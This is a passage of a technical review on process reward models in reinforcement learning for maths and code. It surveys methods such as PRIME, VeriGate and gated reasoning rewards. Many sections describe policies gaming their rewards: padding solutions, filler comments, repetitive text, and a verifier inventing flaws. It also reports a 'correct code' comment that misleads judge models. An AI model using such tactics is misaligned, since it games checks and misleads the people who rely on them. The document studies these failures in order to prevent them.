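DeepSeek used a PRM as a training reward in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024 and had dropped the approach by January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek found PRMs good at reranking finished answers and guiding search, but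 judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the added computation.

The second reason has become more important as models have improved. In preliminary experiments, *Athena* (2025) used a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write the continuations. More than 98% of steps were labeled "correct", because the model usually noticed and corrected earlier mistakes. Such labels contain almost no information about which steps are wrong.

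The word "inevitably" is too strong, since Gadetsky and colleagues later completed two training runs on PRM scores alone without signs of hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for its PRM experiments and says its failures do not show that PRMs cannot work.

Without a PRM, and with rewards only for correct answers and the required format, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a large model can improve greatly without step rewards, but not how it would have done with them. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome rewards for reasoning tasks, so its concern was with learned rewards in general. It used learned preference rewards for other tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

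### Graders that reason before scoring

The PRMs discussed so far in this section output a score directly. A generative PRM first writes an assessment of the step, so it can redo a calculation before judging the step. Zhao and colleagues' PRM also writes and runs a short program to check each step. With 7 billion parameters and 23,000 training examples, it scored higher than Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench. Zhao and colleagues tested it for choosing and correcting solutions, but not as a training reward.

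Rahman and colleagues did run that training. They built two PRMs with 14 billion parameters, both of which judge each step and then the whole solution, but only one of which explains its judgements. The reward was the verdict on the whole solution, provided that the solution had the required format. Starting from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an average accuracy of 34.5% on six benchmarks, they obtained:

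| Reward | PRM's ProcessBench F1 | Policy's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | – | 43.9% |
| PRM without explanations | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| PRM with explanations | 65.7 | 47.4% |

The PRM with explanations was slightly worse at finding errors but clearly better as a reward. This is further evidence that accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts a PRM's value in training.

It also beat rewards based on known answers on all six benchmarks, though by only one problem on each of the two AIME sets. The comparison is not quite even, because the PRM was twice the size of the policy and was trained on the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model. Its verdicts may have passed some of the larger models' knowledge on to the policy, which a check of the final answer cannot do. Even with explanations, the reward still included a format check to stop the policy from appending problems to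 its solutions, as described earlier.

DeepSeek returned to learned rewards in November 2025 for proofs, which have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that did not exist. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real, and made the verifier's reward also depend on that check.

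The model that writes the proofs also assesses its own work. Its proof counts for 76% of the reward and its self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately, but earns 0 if the model claims it is completely correct. This gives the model an incentive to look for mistakes before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier. They collected many analyses of each new proof, confirmed the reported problems with further checks, and used the results as labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Repeated analysis helps when the verifier can sometimes detect a flaw. For example, if each analysis has a 20% chance of detecting it, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. But more analyses will not help with a kind of flaw the verifier cannot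 detect at all.

The finished model used extensive search at test time to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians judged these proofs, so the model cannot have earned the scores by exploiting its own verifier. The paper does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the search. The method also requires repeatedly retraining the grader, which *DeepSeek-R1* had objected to, and it rewards whole proofs instead of individual steps.

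## Can step rewards be tied to the final outcome?

DeepSeek kept its proof verifier useful by retraining it as the proofs improved. Retraining can take less work on problems with known answers, because checking the final answer labels every new solution. But that label applies to the whole solution, and a step reward has to score each step. Researchers have tied step rewards to outcomes in at least four ways, and each can still be hacked to some extent.

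### PRIME: step rewards from outcome labels

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, get step rewards from a reward model that learns only from final answers. In their method, PRIME, the reward model π_φ is itself a language model. Its score for a solution y compares the probability it assigns to y with the probability under the frozen starting model π_ref:

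r_φ(y) = β log[π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

β is a scale factor, set to 0.05. Training treats σ(r_φ(y)) as the predicted chance that the answer is right and minimises the cross-entropy against the checked answers.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits this score into a sum with one term for each token y_t:

r_φ(y_t) = β log[π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

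That term is the token's reward. Suppose that after the first "4" in Maya's problem, the starting model gives "×" a probability of 0.6 and "+" a probability of 0.4. Solutions that multiply usually end in 8, so training might raise the reward model's probability for "×" to 0.9 and lower its probability for "+" to 0.1, without anyone labeling a step. The rewards are then 0.05 · ln(0.9/0.6), or about +0.02, for "×" and 0.05 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about −0.07, for "+".

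The running total of these rewards after t tokens, v_t, is a forecast of the final score. To see this, imagine that the starting model completes the solution from that point in every possible way. Averaging exp(r_φ(y)/β) over those completions gives π_φ(y_≤t)/π_ref(y_≤t), because the π_ref terms for the continuation cancel and the π_φ terms add up to 1. Therefore

v_t = β log E[exp(r_φ(y)/β)]

This average gives more weight to the highest-scoring completions, and each token's reward is the change it makes to the forecast. The method comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which also reports that adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

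PRIME gives each token the checked outcome reward r_o plus all the token rewards from there onward, which add up to r_φ(y) − v_{t−1}. Cui and colleagues also tried using the forecast only as a baseline. Leaving out the usual group baselines, the two advantages are:

- Forecast as baseline: r_o − v_{t−1}
- Token rewards added: r_o + r_φ(y) − v_{t−1}

The first version matches potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero. It averaged 36.6% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.0% without the reward model and 37.8% for the second version. These differences are small and come from single runs. Still, the second version's extra gain came from r_φ(y), the learned estimate of the outcome, which shaping removes to keep the best policy unchanged, so PRIME is safe only while that estimate stays accurate.

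### Updated and frozen reward models

PRIME keeps the estimate accurate by training the reward model alongside the policy. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a rule checks the answers. PRIME then uses the solutions and the results of these checks to update both the reward model and the policy. At the start, π_φ equals π_ref, so every token reward is zero. Everything the reward model learns after that comes from the policy's solutions.

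To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 500,000 extra solutions by other language models and used it in two runs, one with updates and one without. At intervals they paired right and wrong solutions and measured how often the reward model scored the right one higher. The frozen model started out accurate and gradually got worse as the policy changed, while the updated model improved. The policy trained with updates also did better. The best policy came from the version whose reward model started as a plain copy of the policy, without the extra data, perhaps because that reward model was trained only on the kind of solutions it had to score.

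This is good evidence that updating slows the drift described in earlier sections. But the accuracy test compares whole solutions, so it does not show that the credit goes to the right tokens.

After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same algorithm (RLOO) with outcome rewards alone. It reached the same training reward in about 40% as many steps, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it took about half the time. With three other algorithms, PRIME raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

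New outcome labels cannot correct flaws that the outcome check misses. A solution that starts with "4 × 3 = 14" and reaches the correct answer, 8, through a second error is labelled "right", so the update raises the reward for the tokens in both errors. If the policy reaches right answers by recalling memorised results, PRIME will reward whatever text usually comes before those answers. Cui and colleagues write that online updating fundamentally mitigates reward hacking, which is fair for hacks that lead to wrong answers but not for flawed solutions that reach the right one.

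### Conditional reward modelling

The method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, ties each step to a predicted outcome, so it can run without known answers during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues use the step reward log(1 − h(t)), mentioned earlier as a defence against padding, where a trained model predicts h(t), the chance of a first fatal mistake at step t. The chance that a solution is still on course after t steps is

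S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

At the last step T, S(T) is the predicted chance of a correct answer. Each step's reward is the change in log S(t), so the rewards of a whole solution add up to log S(T).

The training data are *Math-Shepherd* solutions. For a right solution, the loss is −log S(T). For a wrong one, it is −log(1 − S(T)) plus a term that rewards the model for placing the first mistake at the labelled step. With this term, the model picked a right answer from 128 candidates for 56.6% of MATH problems, compared with 38.2% without it.

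Suppose the four steps of a sound solution have h values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. Then S(T) is 0.89 and the total reward is −0.11. If the second step is wrong and its h is 0.9, the total falls to −2.36. Ten filler steps with an h of 0.01 would lower either total by 0.10.

#### The test for hacking

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems using several reward models and no known answers. They tracked the reward and the solutions' length, repetitiveness and accuracy. They measured repetitiveness as the share of two- and three-word sequences that had already occurred in the same text.

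As accuracy fell under an ordinary PRM and under one trained to rank steps, solutions grew longer and repetitiveness approached its maximum. In one example, the policy started on a problem about an arithmetic sequence, then repeated "Sum of the first 9 terms:" until only fragments remained. With the conditional reward, training stayed stable and accuracy rose.

The final accuracies, averaged here over the six benchmarks they used, were:

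| Reward | Known answers in training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | no | 36.9% |
| PURE | no | 42.2% |
| Conditional reward | no | 48.5% |
| Verifiable reward only | yes | 43.7% |
| PRIME | yes | 44.5% |
| PURE with verifiable reward | yes | 46.7% |
| Conditional and verifiable reward | yes | 49.7% |

The conditional reward's lead over the verifiable reward comes partly from AIME 2024, where it scored 43.3% against 30.0%, a difference of four problems. Without AIME 2024, the lead is about 3 points. Combining the two rewards lowered the AIME 2024 score to 33.3%. PRIME's small advantage in this comparison also supports it less strongly than the results in its own paper, though the comparison comes from a rival method's developers.

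#### What the conditional reward leaves open

Zhang and colleagues justify their reward with the shaping theorem, which requires the final potential to be the same for every solution. Their final potential is log S(T), which differs between solutions. Without known answers, the policy maximises a learned prediction of success, and actual outcomes affect it only through the reward model's training data.

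A reward that is never positive also favors short replies. A single polite sentence with an h of 0.01 would total −0.01, better than the sound solution's −0.11. To prevent this, the model must give a high h to a last step that leaves the problem unsolved. Replies didn't collapse this way in the reported run, so the model may have learned to do this well enough. But when Zhang and colleagues used the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, which is also never positive, solutions became very short and accuracy fell. Using 1 − h instead of its logarithm led to the same failure even though that reward is positive, so the sign can't be the whole explanation.

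### VeriGate: step scores only when every attempt fails

A learned score can do less damage if training ignores it whenever the answer check is informative. This is the rule in VeriGate, the method behind the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues discussed earlier. For step j of solution i, the advantage is

- (r_i − r̄)/σ(r), if some solutions in the group are right and others wrong
- (c_ij − c̄)/σ(c), if all are wrong
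- 0, if all are right

Here r_i is the checked outcome, c_ij is the sum of the PRM's scores from step j onward, and the bars and σ's denote group means and standard deviations. The first case is plain GRPO.

Suppose a group contains only two solutions to Maya's problem, both wrong. The PRM scores the steps of "4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 9" at 0.9 and 0.1, and those of "4 + 3 = 7, then 20 − 7 = 13" at 0.1 and 0.3. The sums from each step onward are 1.0 and 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 and 0.3 for the second. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation 0.34, so the advantages are:

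| Solution | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 9 | +1.64 | −1.04 |
| 4 + 3 = 7, then 20 − 7 = 13 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Training reinforces the correct multiplication and discourages everything else, whereas GRPO would have provided no training signal here. If a solution in a later group reaches 8, the PRM's scores for that group don't count.

The gate protected training even when the step scores were badly combined. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of a solution's step scores. The model scored 14.2% on a MATH test set and 31.2% on grade-school problems when they used this reward on every problem. It scored 39.6% and 71.0%, about the same as with plain GRPO, when they used the reward only if every attempt failed. Adding the outcome reward to each step's score on every problem worked less well, with no consistent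 improvement at any of four weights.

#### When the PRM has no check

When every attempt in a group fails, the PRM's scores alone determine which solutions are reinforced. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the PRM's systematic biases can still shape training in these groups. As explained earlier, padding a solution can still raise its reward there too.

How much this matters depends on how often the policy fails. With eight samples per problem, the PRM controls most groups if the policy succeeds 1% of the time, but only 6% of them if it succeeds 30% of the time. So the PRM loses influence as the policy improves. But if a hack spread until the policy failed problems it used to solve, the PRM would gain influence, and the gate would not stop it. In the published runs, the share of problems with no success fell, so training moved in the safer direction.

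The main test for hacking, in which the product of step scores rose without improving accuracy, used problems from MATH that the policy still always failed after one pass of GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues also scored solutions with a second PRM that had played no part in training:

| Training reward | Score from the training PRM | Score from the second PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
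| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

VeriGate greatly reduced exploitation of the training PRM but did not increase the share of correct solutions. A higher score from another PRM is weak evidence of better reasoning, since PRMs can share biases.

### Fading out the step reward

Training can also use step rewards early on and then drop them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* on agents that edit film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks of four types: choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cut points (Rough Cut), and adding sound and transitions (Fine Cut). The outcome reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the finished edit. The step reward for each turn of the agent's work was the average of three scores of −1, 0 or +1 from a separate language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

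The advantage for turn t of attempt i was

A_i + λ · (r_it − μ_t)/σ_t

where A_i is the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome, r_it is the turn's score, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn across attempts. One run kept λ at 0.5. Another kept it there for 20 updates and then lowered it to zero by update 30:

λ(u) = 0.5 · [1 − (u − 20)/10]³

The weight drops quickly under this formula, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25.

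When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone, and often reached its limit on turns or text before delivering anything. This may be because a turn that found new relevant information could earn +1, while a routine file operation earned 0. Looking at the footage again could therefore score higher than saving the result.

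| Training | First three task types | Fine Cut | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step-reward weight | about 0.41 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Faded step-reward weight | 0.568 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

On the first three task types, fading did not do meaningfully better than the outcome reward alone, with a difference of only 0.009. It did help on Fine Cut, where attempts averaged more than 60 turns. The judge rated the untrained agent's turns as a much more even mix of good and bad on Fine Cut than on the other tasks, so scoring turns separately should help most there.

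Zhao and colleagues chose the fading period after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and they trained each version once. A developer with a new task would not know in advance when to start fading. Fading also doesn't undo everything the agent learned before it. The faded agent still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes alone, and it ran out of budget more often. For Fine Cut, the outcome score came entirely from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also graded the final test. If the agent learned to exploit that grader, the reported gain would include the effect of that exploitation.

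### The cost of a strict tie

Dense rewards were attractive partly because they could teach something on problems where every attempt fails. The closer a step reward is tied to checked outcomes, the less it can do there:

| Method | Signal when every sampled solution is wrong |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | none |
| PRIME | none |
| Conditional reward | a learned prediction of success |
| VeriGate | PRM scores, with no check |
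| Faded step reward | step scores early in training, none later |

PRIME loses the training signal on hard problems because it trains only on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that PRIME keeps a problem only if the sampled solutions include both right and wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all four samples fail 96% of the time and PRIME drops the problem. Its token rewards can assign credit more precisely on problems the policy sometimes solves, but they don't help the policy find a first solution. Without the filter, the reward model might still rank failed attempts using what it learned from other problems, but there would be no correct attempt at the current problem to confirm the ranking.

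The same limit applies to any method that uses only the sampled solutions and their answers. If all the answers are wrong, they all get the same label, so ranking the solutions requires other information. That information can come from more sampling, as in progress rewards, which use another model's chances of finishing from each step. Cui and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten times as many samples for each step. It can also come from a learned judgement, which is least reliable on hard problems. One approach used in code generation gives a learned reward only to outputs that have passed a check, which avoids unchecked judgements but gives nothing to failed attempts.

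Agrawal and colleagues provide some evidence that an unchecked signal can help. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on the 2,969 MATH problems it had always failed. It then scored 20.0% on the MATH test set with plain GRPO, 35.0% with VeriGate, and 36.4% with the product of step scores. So training with the PRM's scores worked far better than training with almost no signal, and the way of combining the scores made little difference in this test. But all three results were below the 39.8% that plain GRPO reached when trained on the full training set, where checked answers could guide learning on the easier problems.

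The trade-off is less severe when the outcome reward gives partial credit, because it can still rank two unsatisfactory trailers after the step reward has faded to zero. A pass-or-fail check on a mathematical answer gives every wrong answer the same score.

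## What do learned process rewards do in code generation?

Running a program against tests is a stricter check than comparing a final answer with a known one. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests, so using a PRM to catch faulty steps matters less in code than in mathematics. Their outcome reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so it gave the policy no guidance when every attempt failed. They wanted a PRM mainly to provide guidance in those cases.

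### Labelling lines by binary search

Dai and colleagues get their labels from sampled continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does. The beginning of a program is labeled +1 if any of up to 20 continuations passes all the tests, and −1 otherwise. Checking every beginning would be slow, so they use a binary search, which works because if no continuation of the first four lines can pass the tests, no continuation of the first five can either.

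They illustrate the search with five unnamed lines. Here a faulty program for Maya's problem fills them in:

| Line | Code | Check of the program up to this line | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `price = int(input())` | none | +1 |
| 2 | `quantity = int(input())` | none | +1 |
| 3 | `payment = int(input())` | first check: a continuation passes | +1 |
| 4 | `total = price + quantity` | second check: all 20 fail | −1 |
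| 5 | `print(payment - total)` | none | −1 |

The search starts in the middle, at line 3. A continuation from there passes, so lines 1 to 3 get +1 and the search moves to lines 4 and 5. Every continuation from line 4 fails, so lines 4 and 5 get −1. These two checks use at most 40 continuations, compared with up to 100 for checking all five beginnings. A 17-line program, about the average length in their data, needs at most five checks.

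Sampled labels are noisy, and when a binary search assigns them, one unlucky check also affects the labels of every later line. In a real example about choosing a password, the search gave −1 to a function header with no evident mistake and to every line after it. The trained PRM scored that header +0.87 and the next line +0.93, and gave negative scores only after that. Training had apparently averaged out some of the noise in the labels.

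The choice of programs used to train the PRM mattered even more. Dai and colleagues compared four selections on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, using ByteDance's in-house model Doubao-Lite. Training the model on test results alone gave 28.2%. Adding a PRM trained on all the labelled programs lowered this to 26.9%, and two other selections gave 26.9% and 27.8%. Only a PRM trained on programs that failed but had a usable beginning helped, raising the result to 29.8%. They chose this selection on the same benchmark as their main results, which probably inflates the final figure for this model slightly.

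### Extra lines, then comments

During training, the policy received the PRM's score at the end of each line. Dai and colleagues weighted these scores by 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and 0.025 for programs that passed, since the policy needs less guidance when its program works. Because raw scores rewarded padding a program with extra lines, as described earlier, they divided each score by the number of lines, which keeps the total between −1 and 1.

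This left an incentive to write comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. Comments are easier to write than correct code, and a comment after a sound beginning earned the label +1 because it doesn't stop the program from being completed. Like other filler, high-scoring comments raise the average score.

The second repair was to label comments 0 when training the PRM. If the PRM learns this label exactly, comments no longer raise the average of a program whose other lines average above 0. But if a failing program has ten lines that average −0.5, adding ten comments scored 0 would still raise the average to −0.25. The rule also covers only comments, so an unused variable in a sound program still earns +1 because it leaves the program just as easy to complete. Dai and colleagues don't report how many lines or comments programs had under each rule, so the evidence that the repairs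 worked is indirect.

Comments might also raise the scores of the code that follows them, because the PRM reads everything up to the line it is scoring. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found this kind of weakness in general-purpose language models judging whole programs. Putting the comment "correct code" at the top of wrong Python programs reduced the share that GPT-4o recognised as wrong from 63.1% to 51.0%, and the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised from 80.7% to 65.3%. Adding an unused function had mixed effects. These are older models and not PRMs, but a PRM with the same weakness would overrate the lines after such a comment. Scoring the comment itself 0 would not prevent that.

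### The PRM as a starting point for the value function

Dai and colleagues also initialized PPO's value function with the PRM's weights, because the PRM's estimate of whether a partial program can still be completed resembles what the value function has to predict. This is close to Wiewiora's result, described earlier, that a shaping bonus is equivalent to a better starting estimate of value.

The table shows accuracy on 612 LiveCodeBench problems:

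| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting model) | 24.9% | 23.5% |
| PPO with test results | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| + line rewards | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| + value function started from the PRM | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| + both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

Initializing the value function from the PRM helped Qwen more than line rewards did. For Doubao-Lite, only the line rewards helped on their own. Both models did best with the two combined, which raised Qwen's score by 2.6 points, or about 16 problems, over PPO with test results. The results have no error bars, so we can't tell which use of the PRM is better.

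The results also give little evidence that line scores help on problems where nearly every attempt fails, which was the original hope. With both uses of the PRM, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 66.3% on easy problems but only from 1.4% to 1.7% on hard ones. Doubao-Lite improved on medium problems, from 7.2% to 12.0%, and hardly changed on the others. Answer length seemed to matter more than difficulty. The PRM helped with answers longer than 100 tokens and made no difference or did slight harm with shorter ones.

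#### Why this adds no reward to hack

When the PRM only initialises the value function, its scores never enter the reward, so the policy is rewarded for passing tests and not for writing comments. In the simplest version of PPO, the value function is only a baseline, so its errors do not change the average update. Training also keeps fitting the value function to test results, so errors inherited from the PRM should fade.

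A poorly initialized value function can still do damage before its initial errors fade. PPO usually blends the actual return with the value function's predictions at later tokens, and those predictions depend on what the policy writes. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) states that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, but its equation for the blended advantage still contains these later predictions.

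Yuan and colleagues encountered this problem in mathematics when they started a value function from an outcome reward model. That model had learned to score only finished solutions and gave low scores to unfinished ones, so the value function's predictions rose as a solution went on, which inflated the advantages of early tokens. Solutions became much shorter and accuracy fell. They corrected this by first training the value function on the actual returns of a fixed policy. Together with a change to how far rewards carry back to earlier tokens, this raised accuracy on AIME problems from 5.6% to 49.0%. A PRM should be a safer starting point than an outcome reward model because it has learned from unfinished programs.

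The source of the gain in the code experiments is less clear. Dai and colleagues had built their PRM from the value function of an earlier, complete PPO run. The new runs therefore drew on both that earlier training and what the PRM had learned from line labels. A run that reused the old value function directly would have separated the two effects, but they don't report one.

### Paying for reasoning only when the program works

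A reward model can also score the whole of the reasoning that a model writes before its program. *Posterior-GRPO* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that does this, which a 2026 revision renamed ReCode. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately flawed one, with flaws such as factual errors, irrelevant steps and gaps in the logic. A 7-billion-parameter reward model learned from pairs of these versions to prefer the better one.

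The reward for a program is

R = F + O + O · Q

F is 1 if the output has the required format, O is 1 if the program passes every test, and Q is the reasoning score, between 0 and 1. Multiplying Q by O gates the reasoning score, so good reasoning adds no reward if the program fails any test.

When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score Q without the gate, Q neared 1.0 within 50 training steps while the policy's performance stagnated. If all three reward terms have equal weight, a failing program still can't outscore a passing one in the same format. The problem arises in groups where every program fails, because Q alone then determines what training reinforces. A softer gate, which multiplied Q by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict gate over 500 steps.

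With the strict gate, accuracy on four coding benchmarks averaged 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO on test results and 50.4% for the starting model. The first version of the paper reported 57.4% for the gated reward. On LiveCodeBench, the gated reward raised accuracy over plain GRPO from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones. Accuracy on hard problems stayed at 9.7%, which fits the design, because the gate gives failed attempts no guidance. The policy did not pad its reasoning, and its outputs were about 23% shorter than under plain GRPO.

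The gate also affects problems that the policy always solves. When every program in a group passes, differences in Q still produce a signal, and GRPO's normalisation can amplify even very small differences. The learned score alone therefore determines the signal on the easiest problems, whereas VeriGate relies on its PRM only when every attempt fails. Any hacking would do less harm here because the programs must still pass, but the policy could learn to write reasoning that the reward model overrates. This reward model was not very accurate. In the first version of the paper, it picked the sound reasoning in 58% of 187 pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

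Fan and colleagues also tested how closely sound reasoning and working programs go together. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the reasoning behind about 33,000 programs. Programs with reasoning judged sound passed their tests 27% of the time, compared with 23% for those with reasoning judged flawed. About 62% of the passing programs were in the flawed group. The model's judgments matched people's in 91 of 100 checked cases, so judging errors probably don't explain all of these. Tests may rarely give a wrong program full reward, as Dai and colleagues argue, but they don't ensure that the reasoning behind a passing program was sound.

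The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly recommends basing rewards on the results of running the code, using process rewards only as a supplement, and making preference rewards depend on correct execution where possible.

### Spreading penalties over nearby tokens

Programmers already have tools that point to faulty lines. A compiler reports code that it cannot translate, and a linter flags likely mistakes and poor style. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, turn these reports into rewards for single tokens. Their main task was to write small web applications with React, a widely used library for web interfaces. A language model also read each program and named up to three of its worst lines. The reward for token t is

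r_t = G + w · Σ p_ℓ · max(0, 1 − d/4)

G is a score for the whole program, p_ℓ is the negative penalty for flagged line ℓ, d is the distance in lines between the token and that line, and w is a weight. The sum runs over all flagged lines. A compiler error has a penalty of −1, so with w = 1, tokens on the flagged line lose 1, and tokens one, two and three lines away lose 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

The advantage compares each token with the whole group:

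A_t = (r_t − μ)/σ, where μ = (1/K) Σ_k (1/L_k) Σ_t r_t

K is the number of programs in the group, and L_k is the number of tokens in program k. Dividing by L_k gives every program equal influence on the mean, regardless of length. σ is the standard deviation computed with the same weights.

Each token gets credit only for its own reward, and the line penalties are never positive, so extra lines can't add up to a large total. Filler lines may still get a small positive advantage. Suppose a group contains similar 20-line programs with the same G, each with one compiler error near the middle. The penalties total −4 per program, or −0.2 per line on average. Every line far from an error is 0.2 above the mean and gets a positive advantage, even if it does nothing useful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is not potential-based shaping and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays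 the same. They rely on making the whole-program score much larger than the line penalties.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a compile rate above 80% on applications for new requests by training step 40. Plain GRPO approached that rate only near step 90, and two newer variants of GRPO reached it around steps 65 to 70. The paper reports a speed-up over GRPO of up to 1.9 times. Part of the speed-up comes from the line penalties, which provided information that the plain GRPO run did not receive. Each configuration ran only once, on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

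PURE reached about 84% in the same test and then fell to 61%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it fell because its process rewards add up without limit. That explanation is doubtful, because PURE replaced the sum of the rewards with their minimum to avoid this.

#### The fewest signals that avoid hacking

Compilers and linters use almost no compute, while each language-model judge needs an extra model call for every program. Yang and colleagues therefore tested how much of the reward they could remove. With only the compiler and linter rewards, the compile rate rose to about 74%, but the applications showed a blank page. In one example, a request for a crop rotation planner produced a heading and two labelled input fields, followed by unfinished code and meaningless words.

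Adding a language model judge, which read the code and scored how well it did the task, removed this failure. A second judge, which saw only a screenshot of the result, improved the appearance but was not needed for stable training. The paper recommends always using the compiler, the linter and the code judge, and adding the screenshot judge when appearance matters enough to justify running it. The experiment supports the need for the code judge, but it gives weaker evidence that the compiler and linter are also needed, because it did not include training with the code judge alone.

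More detailed feedback could also make training worse. In one variant, a single model call scored the screenshot and chose which lines of code to penalize, and the compile rate fell 23.6 points from its peak by the end of training. The fall was 2.0 points when a separate call chose the lines after the score was fixed, and 5.0 points when the screenshot judge gave no line penalties.

A code judge is a learned proxy, so the recipe may not hold for stronger policies or longer training. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, judges that only read a web page's source code can be exploited through length. The team's alternative is a judge that operates the finished page in a browser, which resists this hack because it scores what the page does.

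### Steps and checks in code and mathematics

A written solution to a mathematics problem usually divides naturally into steps. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *FunPRM* that code has no such obvious unit. Treating each line as a step can produce hundreds of steps. The end of a line can also be hard to identify, because Qwen's tokeniser often merges the line break with the characters before it. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by giving line rewards only at the 50 most common tokens that contain a line break.

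Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model to organise its program into short functions and score each function as a step. For each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, they used the resulting PRM to choose among eight programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The chosen programs solved 80.9% of the problems, compared with 78.1% when a PRM that scores lines made the choice and 79.4% when an outcome reward model did. The lead over the outcome reward model is only two problems, and the test used the PRM to select programs, not to train a model.

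Checks also differ in how much work they take. Comparing a final answer in mathematics with a known one takes almost none, while checking code requires a set of tests and a safe place to run them. For a single step, the difference depends on what the check has to establish. A person or a language model can often judge a line of algebra as it stands, but an unfinished program usually can't be run against its tests, so Dai and colleagues had to complete each partial program many times. Their full dataset for Doubao-Lite had 838,000 programs, and a typical one could require up to 100 continuations, each run against the tests.

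*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes another way to label lines of code. A teacher model alters or restructures individual lines, and compiling and running the changed program shows whether it still works. Reinforcement learning with the resulting step rewards improved the pass rate by 5.1% compared with using an outcome reward model.

Compilers and linters give line-by-line feedback with even less computation, but mostly about form, as the blank pages show. Mathematics written in ordinary language has no equivalent tool, so when Yang and colleagues applied their method to AIME problems, they needed Claude Sonnet 4 to mark each step as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 6.6% to 9.6% when every step after the first error scored 0, but the policy barely improved when the judge scored each step independently.

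For agents that work on an existing code base, a step is an action, such as opening a file or editing a function. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards each action by the change in a potential that rises as the agent finds relevant files and makes failing tests pass. Opening the same file again brings no reward, and an agent that breaks a working feature to repair it is penalized for the break before it is rewarded for the repair. The method limits large gains and losses by different amounts, so the penalty and reward may not cancel exactly. It also depends on the tests being a good measure of working code, and models can exploit the tests.

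## Do finer-grained test scores stop models from gaming the tests?

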